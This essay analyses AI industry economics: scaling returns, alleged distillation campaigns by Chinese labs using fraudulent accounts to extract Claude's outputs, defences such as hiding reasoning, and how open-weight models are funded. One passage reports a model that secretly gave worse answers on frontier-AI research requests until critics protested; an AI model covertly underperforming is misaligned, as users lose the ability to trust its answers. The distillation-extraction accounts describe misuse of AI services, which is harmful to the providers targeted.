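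Grogan's best evidence is GPT-5. Epoch AI found that OpenAI had increased training compute about a hundredfold with each full generation until then, but used less for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5. Kaplan's comparison of OpenAI's models, as reported by 机器之心, helps explain why. He compares each model's pretraining loss, which measures how badly a base model predicts text, with its score on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

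| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Ability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 had the best pretraining of the four and scored 10 points higher than GPT-4o. o3 had almost the same pretraining as GPT-4o but scored 22 points higher because of reinforcement learning. Larger pretraining runs still helped in 2025, but reinforcement learning helped more, so OpenAI spent money on that first. Epoch AI expected larger runs to return because the supply of computing power was growing faster than the runs.

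Pretraining improved quickly in 2026, whatever the size of the runs. Anthropic's loss stayed at 0.279 through three versions of Claude Sonnet in 2024 and early 2025. It was 0.250 for Mythos Preview in April 2026, 0.237 for Fable 5.2 and 0.225 for the unreleased November model. METR found that OpenAI's loss had been falling four to ten times faster since the start of 2026, but that improvement on the capabilities index hadn't sped up to match. Better pretraining may now add less to a finished model's ability, though the index's benchmarks may also be slow to reflect the gain.

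Ho and colleagues' formula suggests that the return on each extra dollar has always been falling. Ability rises with the logarithm of compute, so going from a $100 million run to a $1 billion run adds as much as going from $10 million to $100 million. By their estimate, each tenfold increase adds 0.39 points on their scale, and the best models gained 0.55 points a year. A developer that always spent a tenth as much as the leader, with equally good methods, would therefore stay about eight months behind. The leader's larger run is profitable only while enough customers will pay for that eight-month lead.

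OpenAI's final runs in 2024 cost about 18 times as much as Z.ai's did over the following months, which by the formula should put Z.ai about 11 months behind. But GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026, was three to six months behind on most general measures. The comparison is loose because the spending figures are older than that model and OpenAI's money covered several models. Open-weight models also trailed by eight to ten months on private benchmarks, which is closer to the prediction. If the shorter lag is real, though, Z.ai did better than its own training budget can explain. One possible reason is that followers can train on the answers of the leaders' models, and so benefit from computing that the leaders paid for.

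## How much can followers copy from the leaders?

A rival can use distillation to train a weaker model (the student) on the answers of a leading lab's stronger one (the teacher). If distillation works well, developers of free models can stay near the frontier for a fraction of the leaders' spending.

### How a student learns from a teacher

Suppose a developer wants its model to get better at fixing broken programs. It sends 100,000 of them to the teacher, which returns its reasoning and a corrected version of each. The developer runs the corrected programs and discards those that still fail. It then trains the student to predict the text of the remaining examples token by token, until the student tends to write fixes much as the teacher would.

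Distillation saves money on the later stages of training, but the student still needs a pretrained base model to start from. A model that learns by trial and error might solve a hard problem once in 200 attempts (an invented figure), and its developer pays for all 200 to get one success to learn from. The finished teacher might need only one or two attempts, and the follower pays only for those. The follower also needs fewer experiments to find out which exercises produce the skill. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a briefing from the Frontier Model Forum, the leading labs' industry body, describes distillation as a cheap way to move abilities from large models to small ones with little loss.

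Lambert notes in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that "distillation" originally had a narrower meaning, in which the student model learns the probability the teacher gives to every possible next word. After "your parcel has", a teacher might give "arrived" 60 percent and "shipped" 30 percent. An API doesn't reveal enough of these probabilities, so a rival has to learn from the chosen words alone. Lambert calls this training on synthetic data and considers it arguably the most useful method researchers have for improving models day to day.

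### What the leading labs allege

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to extract Claude's abilities. It counted more than 16 million exchanges, mostly about coding, tool use and agentic work. MiniMax allegedly moved nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of its release.

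In September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) extended the accusation to seven Chinese labs and gave counts for five of them. The counts cover different periods, so they don't show which lab copied most intensively.

| Lab | Exchanges alleged in February | Exchanges alleged in September | Period of the September count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | | 151 million | May to July |
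| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 23 million | May to July |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
| Z.ai | | 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi | | 400,000 | 20 days in March and April |
| MiniMax | 13 million | | |

Other companies and the American government have made similar complaints. After R1 came out in early 2025, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of copying its models' reasoning, and Google and OpenAI complained about Chinese companies in February 2026, as Lawfare reported. On 8 September, three American security agencies named six Chinese firms in a joint advisory, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026). The agencies said that drawing on established models could lower a developer's research, computing and electricity costs.

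OpenAI was slower to accuse Moonshot. In July, after a White House official had accused the company of large-scale distillation, OpenAI's president said it was too early to tell whether Kimi K3 had learned from OpenAI's models (The Next Web, *OpenAI’s Brockman Says Kimi K3 Is ‘Pretty Good,’ Won’t Confirm Distillation*). On 30 September, OpenAI accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*). Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, noted that OpenAI offered no hard evidence linking Moonshot to the distillation.

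The accused companies have said little. None of the three labs named in February had replied publicly when TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* appeared. Alibaba didn't answer a June request for comment from Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper (Chen and Zhang, 2026, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*). Taboga writes that Moonshot has neither confirmed nor denied using such data to train K3.

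China's commerce ministry called the claims in the American advisory groundless and said that developers everywhere, including American ones, use distillation (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). It also threatened countermeasures if Washington used the issue to suppress Chinese firms.

In October, Taboga described the claims as contested and unadjudicated. The accusers compete with the accused, and Anthropic used its February post to argue for tighter controls on chip exports. But several companies and agencies have made similar allegations, and Anthropic says it traced some accounts to named researchers. Some Chinese labs probably trained on American models' answers, but how much they gained from it is much less clear.

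### What the answers are worth

In a letter to American lawmakers about Alibaba, Anthropic said the copying turned "hundreds of billions of dollars" of American investment into a subsidy for foreign competitors. That figure is roughly what Americans have spent on AI, and it doesn't measure what a rival gains from copying a model's answers.

Lambert estimates that the February campaigns produced 150 to 400 billion tokens, assuming each exchange contained 10,000 to 25,000. Olmo 3, an open model he worked on, used about 20 billion tokens of this kind of training data, and he thinks ten times as much would be reasonable. So Moonshot and MiniMax may have collected enough to noticeably improve the later stages of their training. He considers DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges too few to matter.

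The answers would have been cheap even at full price. On Lambert's assumption, MiniMax's 13 million exchanges total 130 to 325 billion tokens. At the $25 per million tokens Anthropic charged for Claude Opus 4.8's output, they would have cost $3 million to $8 million, or 2 to 6 percent of the $141 million MiniMax spent on research computing in a year. By the same method, Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would have cost $38 million to $94 million. These figures are probably too high, because some of the tokens were input, which is cheaper.

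Some of the exchanges may not have gone into training. Anthropic alleges that Moonshot passed almost 300,000 customer requests to Claude over ten days and presented the answers as Kimi's. It also says Alibaba used Claude to help write its model-training software.

Lambert sees distillation as a way to buy computing power. A lab that can't get enough chips can pay for tokens by the million, without the large advance commitment that a research cluster needs. Open developers in the United States do something similar. For Olmo 3, Lambert's team used millions of chip-hours of donated supercomputer and cloud time to generate synthetic data.

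Lambert still doubts that distillation is decisive for the Chinese labs. Using another model's answers to improve a student model is itself a research problem, and researchers have often found that training on a particular teacher's answers made the student worse. He also doubts that anyone could easily estimate how many months distillation takes off the labs' lag.

### Where imitation stops working

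A student that copies a teacher can go wrong on long tasks. Taboga explains that it learns only from the situations the teacher got into. If the student makes a mistake the teacher wouldn't have made, it reaches a situation its training never covered, and it may then make more mistakes. If the chance of leaving the teacher's path is ε at each step, and the steps are independent, the chance of leaving it at least once in *T* steps is:

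1 − (1 − ε)^*T*

If a student model has a 1 percent chance of leaving the leader's path at each step, it has a 63 percent chance of leaving it at least once in a hundred-step task. It may still finish the task if it can recover. If the student could repair nine departures in ten, only 0.1 percent of steps would cause lasting damage, and about 10 percent of hundred-step tasks would fail. Reinforcement learning teaches this kind of recovery and imitation doesn't, because in reinforcement learning the model practises on situations that its own mistakes produce.

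In small experiments, *The Distillation Game* (2026) trained Llama-3.2-3B, a small open-weight model, on worked answers from GPT-5.4 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the model scored 3 percent after training on questions and final answers alone, and between 52 and 55 percent after training on the worked answers. On MATH, a harder set, its score rose only from 11 percent to between 12 and 16 percent.

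*Beyond Imitation* (2026) tested student models of four sizes on olympiad mathematics and coding. The table shows the change in score after distillation, in percentage points.

| Student's parameters | Mathematics | Coding |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | +4.30 | +3.66 |
| 1.7 billion | +2.58 | +2.44 |
| 4 billion | 0.00 | +1.83 |
| 8 billion | −1.03 | +0.61 |

In *ForkLeft* (2026), a student model with 4 billion parameters gained an average of 2.9 points from the weakest teacher and 4.9 from the strongest, which had 30 billion parameters. That student had solved only 48 percent of the mathematics problems beforehand, so it had plenty of room to improve. A student with 8 billion parameters gained only 3.2 points from the strongest teacher.

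Together, these results suggest that a student learns most from a teacher well ahead of it, and less as it catches up. If so, distillation would help a developer that is far behind get close to the frontier, but would help one already near it less. The pattern may not hold for models as large as Kimi K3, which has 350 times as many parameters as the largest of these students.

The teacher can also help with reinforcement learning by writing exercises and grading the student's attempts. In *Compete Then Collaborate* (2026), researchers had leading commercial models solve programming tasks and kept only the solutions that passed hidden tests. Training an already competent student to imitate these solutions failed to improve it or made it worse. The student improved when the researchers turned the same material into exercises with automatic checks and let it learn by trial and error.

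According to Anthropic, DeepSeek used Claude to grade answers, and Z.ai used it to write tasks and judge results. A follower that works this way avoids much of the weakness Taboga describes, but it has to generate the student's attempts on its own chips. Lambert points out that these attempts use most of the computing power in reinforcement learning and that another model can't supply them.

None of these experiments measures how many months distillation takes off the lag. Anthropic says its own research found significant gains from fewer exchanges than the Chinese labs collected, but gives no figures. The founder of ByteDance, which isn't among the labs Anthropic accused, reportedly barred researchers from distilling rivals' models in 2023 and accepted slower progress as a result (Stan (2026), in *ByteDance banned AI distillation in 2023, before it was useful*). His decision suggests that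 people building these models expected copying to save time, but it doesn't show how much.

### Leaders are their own best teachers

A lab that owns the strongest model has several advantages over outsiders in using it to train cheaper ones. The lab can see the model's full reasoning and exact output probabilities, pays the cost of running it instead of the retail price, and can start before it goes on sale. Lambert says the leading labs keep some models only to generate training data.

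Anthropic released Claude Haiku 5.5 two weeks after Claude Opus 5.5, and Village offers in-house distillation as one explanation for such quick follow-ups. A rival that began collecting Opus 5.5's answers on release day would probably still have been training when Haiku appeared. *ForkLeft* found that stronger teachers produced larger gains in small models. If that holds at full scale, the advantage of distilling in-house also grows with the lab's lead.

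Distillation can produce a student model that outperforms its teacher. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was for a time better than Anthropic's larger Opus model, and Lambert attributes this largely to distillation from internal versions of Opus. He argues from this case that Chinese labs could in principle overtake American ones while learning from them, though he thinks this is unlikely.

The results of *COLE* (2025), a French-language benchmark, fit this account. Closed models took the top 23 places. The "mini" versions of leading closed models beat larger open-weight models and did about as well as the full-sized versions. Distillation or better private training data could explain the minis' results.

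Leading labs may hurt free models more by distilling their flagships into small closed models than by selling the flagships themselves. Most customers of free models don't need Opus, but a small closed model with much of Opus's skill competes directly for their work. In Village's comparison, OpenAI's and Anthropic's cheaper models had by October 2026 overtaken open-weight models at most of the budgets where open-weight models led in June. Makers of small free models can still distill from a good teacher, because anyone with enough chips can run a large open-weight model and see its full reasoning and probabilities.

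### Hiding the reasoning

Leaders can try to make their models less useful for training followers' models. The text a model writes while working out an answer is the most useful part for that training, so labs now hide or summarise it. Lambert thinks fear of distillation is also why Google quickly stopped showing the full reasoning of its Gemini models.

In *The Distillation Game*, student models learned less from summarised reasoning than from full reasoning, but still learned a fair amount. They generally learned even less from answers alone. Anthropic reported in October 2026 that its new safeguards reduced the data distillers could collect by 90 to 99 percent, and that distillers extracted 10 to 100 times fewer reasoning tokens than before. Some honest customers also had to spend time changing their software because of the safeguards.

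A lab that loses 99 percent of its data doesn't necessarily lose 99 percent of the benefit. Alibaba would still have 1.5 million of its 151 million exchanges. At Lambert's upper figure, that is about 38 billion tokens, nearly twice what Olmo 3 used. Models that Chinese labs train in 2027 will be a better test, since those on sale in late 2026 probably learned from data collected earlier.

The labs' contracts are a weaker defence. They generally forbid customers to train competing models on their models' answers, but Lambert writes that nobody has enforced the ban against smaller developers. Academics and developers of open models in the United States used to worry about the ban, but mostly stopped in 2024. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, but says seven labs there used it anyway.

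### Holding back the best models

A lab could protect its strongest model by not selling it. Anthropic restricts Mythos 5 to selected users and sells Fable 5 to everyone. *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, by Lambert at Interconnects, quotes Anthropic's explanation that Fable passes some sensitive requests, such as those about hacking, to the weaker Opus 4.8. This doesn't happen in more than 95 percent of sessions, and in those Fable performs about as well as Mythos. Rivals can therefore still buy access to Mythos's general ability, but not to most of its hacking ability.

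Hacking is a rough test of how well followers do when they have few good answers to copy. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that K3 lagged badly at writing attacks, despite good scores elsewhere, because the leading labs block those answers, leaving K3 few to learn from. Anthropic reports that Z.ai tried to learn hacking from Fable, gave up, and then turned to Opus 4.6 and another American lab's top model, whose safeguards it considered weaker.

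But one lab's restraint delayed the spread of attack capabilities only briefly. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November, about five months after Mythos 5 came out, and in December AISI found the two models comparable in simulated attacks. Anthropic said in September that it had seen no attempts to distil either Mythos 5 or its predecessor. Moonshot may have learned from other labs' models or from its own training.

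A lab also loses sales by withholding a model. If a follower needs four months to match a model after seeing it, a lab that delays the release by two months still gets only four months of sales before the follower catches up. The lab gains from the delay only if it uses the model privately in the meantime, to train cheaper models or speed up its research.

Lambert notes in Interconnects that delaying API releases, as he expects leading labs to do, would also save scarce computing power for more profitable uses. But he thinks no leading lab will abandon its API soon. A lab could instead offer its best model only inside its own products, such as a coding agent, where it would still earn money and could watch more closely for copying.

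### Chips as a limit on copying

Export controls may do more to preserve the lead than any of these measures, because followers need their own chips for reinforcement learning. Just Security cites a Federal Reserve analysis from October 2025 that put the American share of the world's high-end AI computing capacity at about 74 percent and China's at 14 percent. It also cites the Brookings Institution's view that distillation may partly explain how Chinese labs come so close to American ones with far less computing capacity.

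Ho and colleagues' formula gives a rough estimate of how much this difference in computing matters. The American share is 5.3 times the Chinese one. With equally good methods, that much extra computing would add 0.168 × ln(5.3), or 0.28 points, on their scale of ability. The best models gained 0.55 points a year, so the advantage equals about six months of progress. Just Security reports a similar average lag of seven months for Chinese models since 2023. The match may be a coincidence, since a country's total capacity doesn't determine how much computing one lab uses for one model.

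Anthropic and Lambert both favour controls on chips, though they disagree about much else. Anthropic argues that large-scale distillation requires advanced chips. Lambert thinks that fully preventing distillation is almost impossible and that restricting chip sales would have far more effect. Chip controls have also been evaded, if the White House is right that Moonshot obtained banned Nvidia chips.

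### What the leaders learn from free models

Knowledge also flows from the followers to the leaders. *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works* describes two methods in K3 that Moonshot had already published. One reduces the memory and arithmetic a model needs for long texts. The other lets each layer of the network draw selectively on earlier layers. Moonshot said these and other changes made K3's training about 2.5 times as efficient as its predecessor's.

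If methods normally become six times as efficient each year, as Ho and colleagues estimate, a 2.5-fold gain equals about six months of progress. A leading lab could adopt the published methods without paying Moonshot or breaking any contract. It would gain little if it already had methods as good, but outsiders can't tell whether it did because the leading labs publish less about their own methods.

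Moonshot can learn from Claude's answers but not from its parameters, while Anthropic can download K3 and study how it works. Open releases therefore help free models catch up with one another, but make it harder for a free model to get ahead of the closed ones through better methods.

### When AI does the research

Some people expect the leading labs to pull away once their models can do much of the work of building the next ones (recursive self-improvement). In October 2026, Google DeepMind found no significant speed-up in its own progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). AI wrote most of its production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88 percent of code changes, and the company's internal measure of ability had risen at a steady rate. The company attributed an unusually good result for its Gemini 4 Argon model to more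 computing power and investment.

In an interview published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026). His account and the October one could both be true if AI helped the lab release models more often without making their ability rise faster over a year. The October account deserves more weight for now because it is based on measurements.

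Lambert calls claims that recursive self-improvement will give closed labs a lead others can't close "overblown", and expects fast progress across the whole field. A simple calculation partly supports him. Suppose AI doubles a lab's pace of research once its best model reaches a certain level of ability, and the follower reaches that level four months after the leader. In those four months, the leader makes as much progress as it used to make in eight. Once the follower speeds up too, the leader is twice as far ahead in ability as before, but the follower still reaches each new level four months later.

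The lag grows only if the speed-up also depends on something the follower can't get in time. Computing power is the obvious candidate, since automated researchers need chips both to operate and to run experiments. But followers can use the leaders' public models for their own research, as Alibaba allegedly did with Claude, so they may not have to wait for an equally capable free model.

Anthropic tried to limit this use. When it launched Fable 5 in June 2026, it added hidden safeguards that reduced the model's help with developing frontier AI. Anthropic estimated that they would affect about 0.03 percent of traffic (Willison, 2026). Willison objected to a model that secretly gave worse answers, and other researchers also protested. The next day Anthropic apologised and said that hiding the safeguards was "the wrong tradeoff" (quoted in Willison, 2026). It made them visible, so developers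 can now tell when a request triggers them and take the work to another model.

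## Who pays for models that are given away?

Training on answers from the leading labs' models makes a free model cheaper to build, but its developer still has to pay for chips, researchers and its own training runs. The money can come from customers, investors, profits on other products, governments or donors. The Chinese labs got most of theirs from investors in 2026.

### Selling access to a model anyone can host

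A developer can host its own free model and charge by the token or by subscription. Lambert writes in Interconnects' *What comes next with open models* that Moonshot and Z.ai have found strong demand for their coding subscriptions, even though anyone can download the models. Most people would rather pay for a cheap service than work out how to run a large model.

DeepSeek's revenue from January to July 2026 was about 475 million yuan ($70.7 million), roughly ten times its revenue for all of 2025, according to The Information's *DeepSeek’s Revenue Reaches $70 Million as of July, Tenfold Jump from 2025*. 张's *报道：DeepSeek前七个月营收4.75亿元、同比增长10倍，API毛利率达82.9%*, a Chinese summary of that report and of Bloomberg's coverage, gives a gross margin of 82.9 percent on API sales and 44.6 percent for the whole company. Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the direct cost of serving customers. The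 API figure fits the accounts DeepSeek published in 2025, which implied about 15 cents of chip rent per dollar of sales at list prices. The company-wide margin is probably lower because the free chat app uses chips and earns nothing.

DeepSeek's margin is high, but its sales are too small to cover its hardware spending. Over the seven months, it made a gross profit of about 212 million yuan ($32 million) and spent about 11 billion yuan ($1.6 billion), 23 times its revenue, renting and buying AI hardware. Its net loss was only 715 million yuan, so its accounts recorded about 1.2 billion yuan of costs. Most of the hardware spending will therefore count as a cost in later years, as the chips age. If DeepSeek bought 10 billion yuan of chips and they last five years (both assumptions), they will cost it 2 billion yuan a year.

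In August, DeepSeek raised the price of a million output tokens from V4 Pro, its flagship model, from $0.87 to $1.98 at quiet times and $3.96 at busy ones. Any host could download V4 Pro and charge less, but DeepSeek's income kept rising. Its annualised revenue reached $1 billion by September, up from less than $500 million a few months earlier. The Information's *DeepSeek’s Annualized Revenue Hits $1 Billion as Startup Finalizes $7.5 Billion Fundraising* attributes this to the price rise and the models' continued popularity. With revenue at that level, DeepSeek could spend 2 billion yuan a year on chips, whereas its average revenue from January to July was equivalent to only about 800 million yuan a year.

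DeepSeek would lose this income if other hosts learned to run its models as cheaply as it does, or if closed models did the same work for less. Hosts have copied DeepSeek's published methods since 2025, and a closed model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, went on sale at $0.50 per million tokens written a few weeks after the price rise. Patience also warns that annualised revenue is one month's figure multiplied by twelve, so one good month can make a business look larger than it is.

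### Charging the other hosts

Kimi K3's licence requires large hosts to sign a separate agreement with Moonshot, and Moonshot is using this clause to try to earn money from customers it doesn't serve. In August 2026 it was asking Microsoft, Amazon and Google for up to 30 percent of their revenue from K3, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Moonshot AI in talks with Microsoft, Google, Amazon*. 腾讯科技's *Kimi向微软、亚马逊、谷歌要30%分成，开源模型开始“海外收租”了* reported that some smaller cloud companies had already signed similar agreements. On 21 September Amazon began offering K3 on Bedrock, its service for hosted models, and agreed to share revenue with Moonshot. 吕's (2026) *Kimi与海外云厂商分成模式正式落地* describes a similar deal with Alibaba's cloud but gives no percentages.

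If the online shop bought its email replies from a large cloud at Moonshot's price of 1.35 cents each, a 30 percent share would give Moonshot about 0.4 cents per reply. Moonshot has been short of chips, and it would need none of its own to earn this money. At least ten outside companies already offer the model.

The fee makes K3 more expensive to sell. A host that pays 30 percent of its revenue to Moonshot keeps 70 cents of each dollar, so to break even it must charge at least $1.43 for work that costs it $1 in computing. This makes K3 less competitive with closed models and with free models whose developers charge no fee. A host could promote one of those free models instead, which would cut Moonshot's income.

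The arrangement is also hard to police. At the end of August the companies hadn't settled which revenue would count, what usage data Moonshot could see, or how to audit the number of tokens sold.

### What investors are paying for

Investors have given these companies far more than customers have. DeepSeek raised over $7 billion in June 2026, its first money from outside investors (Dina, 2026, *DeepSeek closes $7bn-plus round with an unusual structure*). Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, put in a controlling share, and the largest other backers were the internet company Tencent and the battery maker CATL. By September DeepSeek was completing a second round of $7.5 billion. The two rounds total about 200 times what it earned from customers in the first seven months of the year.

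Moonshot's value rose from about $4.3 billion at the end of 2025 to $35 billion in July 2026, after K3 came out, according to LatePost's *月之暗面向港交所秘密交表，正式启动 IPO*. In September it was raising money at $50 billion and had filed confidentially to list in Hong Kong. It hoped to raise $3 billion from the listing, according to China Money Network's *Moonshot AI Firm Files for Hong Kong IPO, Eyes $3 Billion Raise* (2026). At a $50 billion valuation, it would have to sell only about 6 percent of the company.

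Z.ai (also known as Zhipu) and MiniMax are listed in Hong Kong, so they publish accounts. LatePost took their revenue figures from those accounts and from calls with investors. The valuations below come from China Money Network, and Moonshot's revenue figure comes from a Bloomberg report relayed by 杨 (2026) in *消息称月之暗面瞄准今年年底 20 亿美元年化收入*.

| Company | Revenue in 2026 | Annualised revenue | Valuation |
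|---|---|---|---|
| Z.ai | $142 million, January to June | $1.6 billion, August | $66 billion |
| DeepSeek | $71 million, January to July | $1 billion, September | $74 billion |
| Moonshot | | over $1 billion, August | $50 billion |
| MiniMax | $117 million, January to June | over $800 million, August | |

Z.ai's annualised figure amounts to $133 million a month, almost as much as it earned in the first half of the year. Its sales may have grown that fast, but ARR, the abbreviation the companies use, can mean either income that recurs predictably, such as subscriptions, or all recent income scaled up to a year, including one-off projects. LatePost notes that Z.ai and MiniMax haven't made clear which they mean. Even if the figures are right, investors value Z.ai at about 41 times its annual revenue, Moonshot at 50 times and DeepSeek at 74 times.

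These prices make sense only if investors expect much larger profits later. They can lose that confidence quickly. Z.ai's shares fell 35 percent in the days around K3's release. New sales reduce the need for funding less than they would at an ordinary software company, because serving each extra customer takes more chips. Outside shareholders may also press a company to stop giving away its best product. DeepSeek is less exposed to this pressure if Liang keeps control.

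### Giving away one product to sell another

A company can also profit from a free model by selling something that people use with it, such as chips. Suppose a business spends $1,000 a month on a closed model at $1 per million tokens, of which $0.40 pays for chips and $0.60 goes to the model's developer. It gets a billion tokens, and the chip supplier gets $400. If a free model does the same work for $0.40 per million tokens, the same budget buys 2.5 billion tokens and the chip supplier gets all $1,000. Even if the business bought only 1.5 billion tokens, the supplier would get $600. The supplier gains whenever cheaper models lead people to use more tokens, so it may profit from funding a free model.

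The software writer Joel Spolsky called this strategy "commoditize the complement". Gee (2026), in *The Structural Case for Open-Source AI*, traces it to Intel in 1995. Intel had about 85 percent of the processor market and wanted cheaper computers so that people would buy more of them. Cutting processor prices would have cost it money on almost every computer sold, so it began making motherboards, the circuit boards that hold the processor, and took about 15 percent of that market. Rivals had to match its low prices, which made all motherboards cheaper, while Intel paid for the discount only on its own. Google later paid to develop Android and gave it to phone makers because it feared that Apple would charge ever more for access to people searching on iPhones.

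Companies have also made money from free software they didn't write. Taboga argues that free web-server software helped create the commercial internet, which increased demand for databases and cloud computing. Microsoft first opposed Linux and later sold it on Azure, its cloud platform. Amazon built a business by charging customers to run free databases, such as MySQL, that others had written. Gee argues that free software won only where some company took on the work of keeping it running. Free desktop programs such as OpenOffice did much worse, because users still depended on Microsoft's file formats and were used to its programs.

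Nvidia has the clearest reason to follow this strategy. According to Gee, it has committed $26 billion to training its own open-weight models. Taboga puts its revenue at $82 billion in the quarter ending in April 2026, so this is about 8 percent of a year's revenue at that rate. Assuming Nvidia keeps 70 cents of each extra dollar of sales, $37 billion in extra sales would repay the commitment. Lambert says that building models also teaches Nvidia what its customers will need next, and that he can't see another company with such an obvious reason to be open.

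Nvidia would lose that reason to pay for free models if they mainly helped to sell other companies' chips. Gee notes that DeepSeek had begun serving its models on Huawei's chips by June 2026. The strategy would also fail if the leading labs would buy every chip Nvidia could make anyway, since free models would then add little to its sales.

Alibaba sells computing power through its cloud and charges customers to run its Qwen models there, according to *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025). The paper cites an August 2026 Hugging Face count of more than 150,000 published models adapted from Qwen. Their owners are potential hosting customers, though they don't have to use Alibaba's cloud.

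A cloud company can earn hosting fees from free models that others trained, as Amazon did with free databases. Alibaba's cloud also sells Moonshot's K3, and Alibaba owns shares in Moonshot. Alibaba has a reason to keep paying for Qwen only if Qwen brings in customers that other companies' free models wouldn't.

### Volunteers can't supply a training run

Programmers can build an operating system like Linux from many small contributions, such as a fault fixed over a weekend. This doesn't work for a training run, because one organisation has to assemble and pay for all the chips at once. Taboga therefore calls open-weight models corporate products published for strategic reasons, not a "volunteer commons".

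Volunteers do adapt published models, but their work doesn't accumulate as it does in open-source software. A good fix to Linux becomes part of the next version, whereas an adapted copy of Qwen leaves Alibaba's base model unchanged. Software also lasts longer than models. Moonshot replaced K3 after about three months, so a company that gives models away has to keep paying for new ones. Lambert thinks this makes the complement strategy hard to sustain for a company like Meta, since competing seriously costs billions of dollars.

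Gee accepts that training runs are expensive but thinks the critics compare the wrong things. He sees the open side as several well-funded labs with different methods and constraints that publish their results and learn from one another. DeepSeek had few chips, so it looked for efficient designs that a richer lab might not have tried. Together the labs explore more possibilities than any one closed lab can. This explains well how free models improve so quickly, but not who will pay each lab. The closed labs can also read everything the open ones publish.

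Gee lists five conditions under which free software has beaten paid software. It must be reliable enough, run on widely available hardware, cost at most about a tenth as much, do the important jobs equally well, and compete in a market where customers choose on something other than the code. In May 2026 he considered the cost condition met, because running an open model on one's own machines cost 70 to 500 times less per token than using a closed API. That comparison ignored how many tokens each model needs and how busy the buyer's machines are. By October, Village found that closed models were the best buy at nearly all the budgets it examined. The cost condition no longer holds, except perhaps for the cheapest work.

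### Keeping the best model back

A company can sell its strongest model and give away a weaker one. Meta used to give away its best model. In 2024 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, explained that "selling access to AI models isn't our business model", a remark quoted in *Competing for the Future of AI* (Jamison and Yu, 2026). But in April 2026 Meta released Muse Spark only through its own apps and an API. In October it released another closed model, Muse Wonder, and three days later published the weights of Muse Spark Open, which has 816 billion parameters.

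Patience writes that Meta makes no money directly from either its free model or Muse Wonder. Meta has no cloud business or sales force for large companies, and Patience expects the free model to be good enough for many of the buyers that Muse Wonder needs. Meta can afford this while its advertising business covers the costs, but the free model would be easy to cut if Meta became serious about selling Muse Wonder.

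OpenAI and Google keep a wider gap between their open and closed models. OpenAI's gpt-oss, released in August 2025, and Google's Gemma are families of small models. Google built Gemma from the same research as its closed flagship models, so its closed business has already paid for much of the work. Taboga sees these releases as a repeat of the 1990s, when software companies supplied the free product themselves and earned money from the services around it. A free model from OpenAI or Google can also attract users who would otherwise choose a Chinese one.

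The labs have to keep these free models weaker than their cheapest paid ones to avoid competing with themselves. A price cut like Luna's makes this harder because it leaves less room between a model that people will pay for and one worth giving away. The labs could also stop releasing free models at any time without losing revenue. With this funding, they will probably keep releasing small free models but are unlikely to release one that rivals the best closed models.

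### Governments and donors

China's central and local governments support its AI labs with investment funds, public spending on computing centres, and vouchers that lower companies' bills for computing power, data and model use. China Mobile, a state-owned phone company, was among the investors that put more than $2 billion into Moonshot in May 2026. But Taboga warns against attributing a low price or training cost to subsidies alone, because efficient engineering and commercial strategy can also lower prices.

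State support lasts only as long as the state's interest in open models. Alderson says Beijing could merge China's labs into one or two, as it did with its train makers. A merged lab would have fewer domestic rivals and so less need to win users by giving its models away. The government already influences private labs. Moonshot, for example, had to move its legal home to mainland China to meet the regulatory requirements for its listing.

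Donors help pay for some free models. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), an American non-profit, publishes the training data and code for its Olmo models as well as the weights. It relies partly on donated computing time and doesn't depend on selling tokens, so price cuts by the leading labs can't take away its income.

Donations have not paid for models near the frontier. Lambert, who worked on Olmo, calls it a major step down in quality from Qwen among small models. A single frontier training run can cost hundreds of millions of dollars, and donors would have to find a similar sum for each new generation of models. A group of governments could raise that much, as Silicon Continent proposes, but the funding would depend on each new budget.

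### When does publishing a model pay?

The economics paper *Open Sourcing GPTs* (Habibi, 2025) treats a company's decision to release a model as a choice between faster improvement and immediate income. Outsiders improve a published model, and the company can use their improvements in its own products. If the company keeps the model closed for a further period, it earns money from the API but gets no outside help.

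The best choice depends on how many of the products that could use the model belong to the company. In a simplified version, let *s* be the company's share of those products. It receives a share *s* of the benefit from any improvement, and outsiders, who own the rest, contribute in proportion to 1 − *s*. The gain from publishing is then proportional to:

*s* × (1 − *s*)

Multiplying a company's share of the products AI could improve by the share it doesn't own gives 0.01 for a company with 1 percent, 0.21 for one with 30 percent and 0.05 for one with 95 percent. Habibi's full model gives the same inverted U, with companies in the middle the most likely to publish their models. Companies with a small share prefer API income, and dominant ones gain little from outside help. Habibi argues that AI has so many uses that even the largest technology companies own only a modest share of the products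 it could improve.

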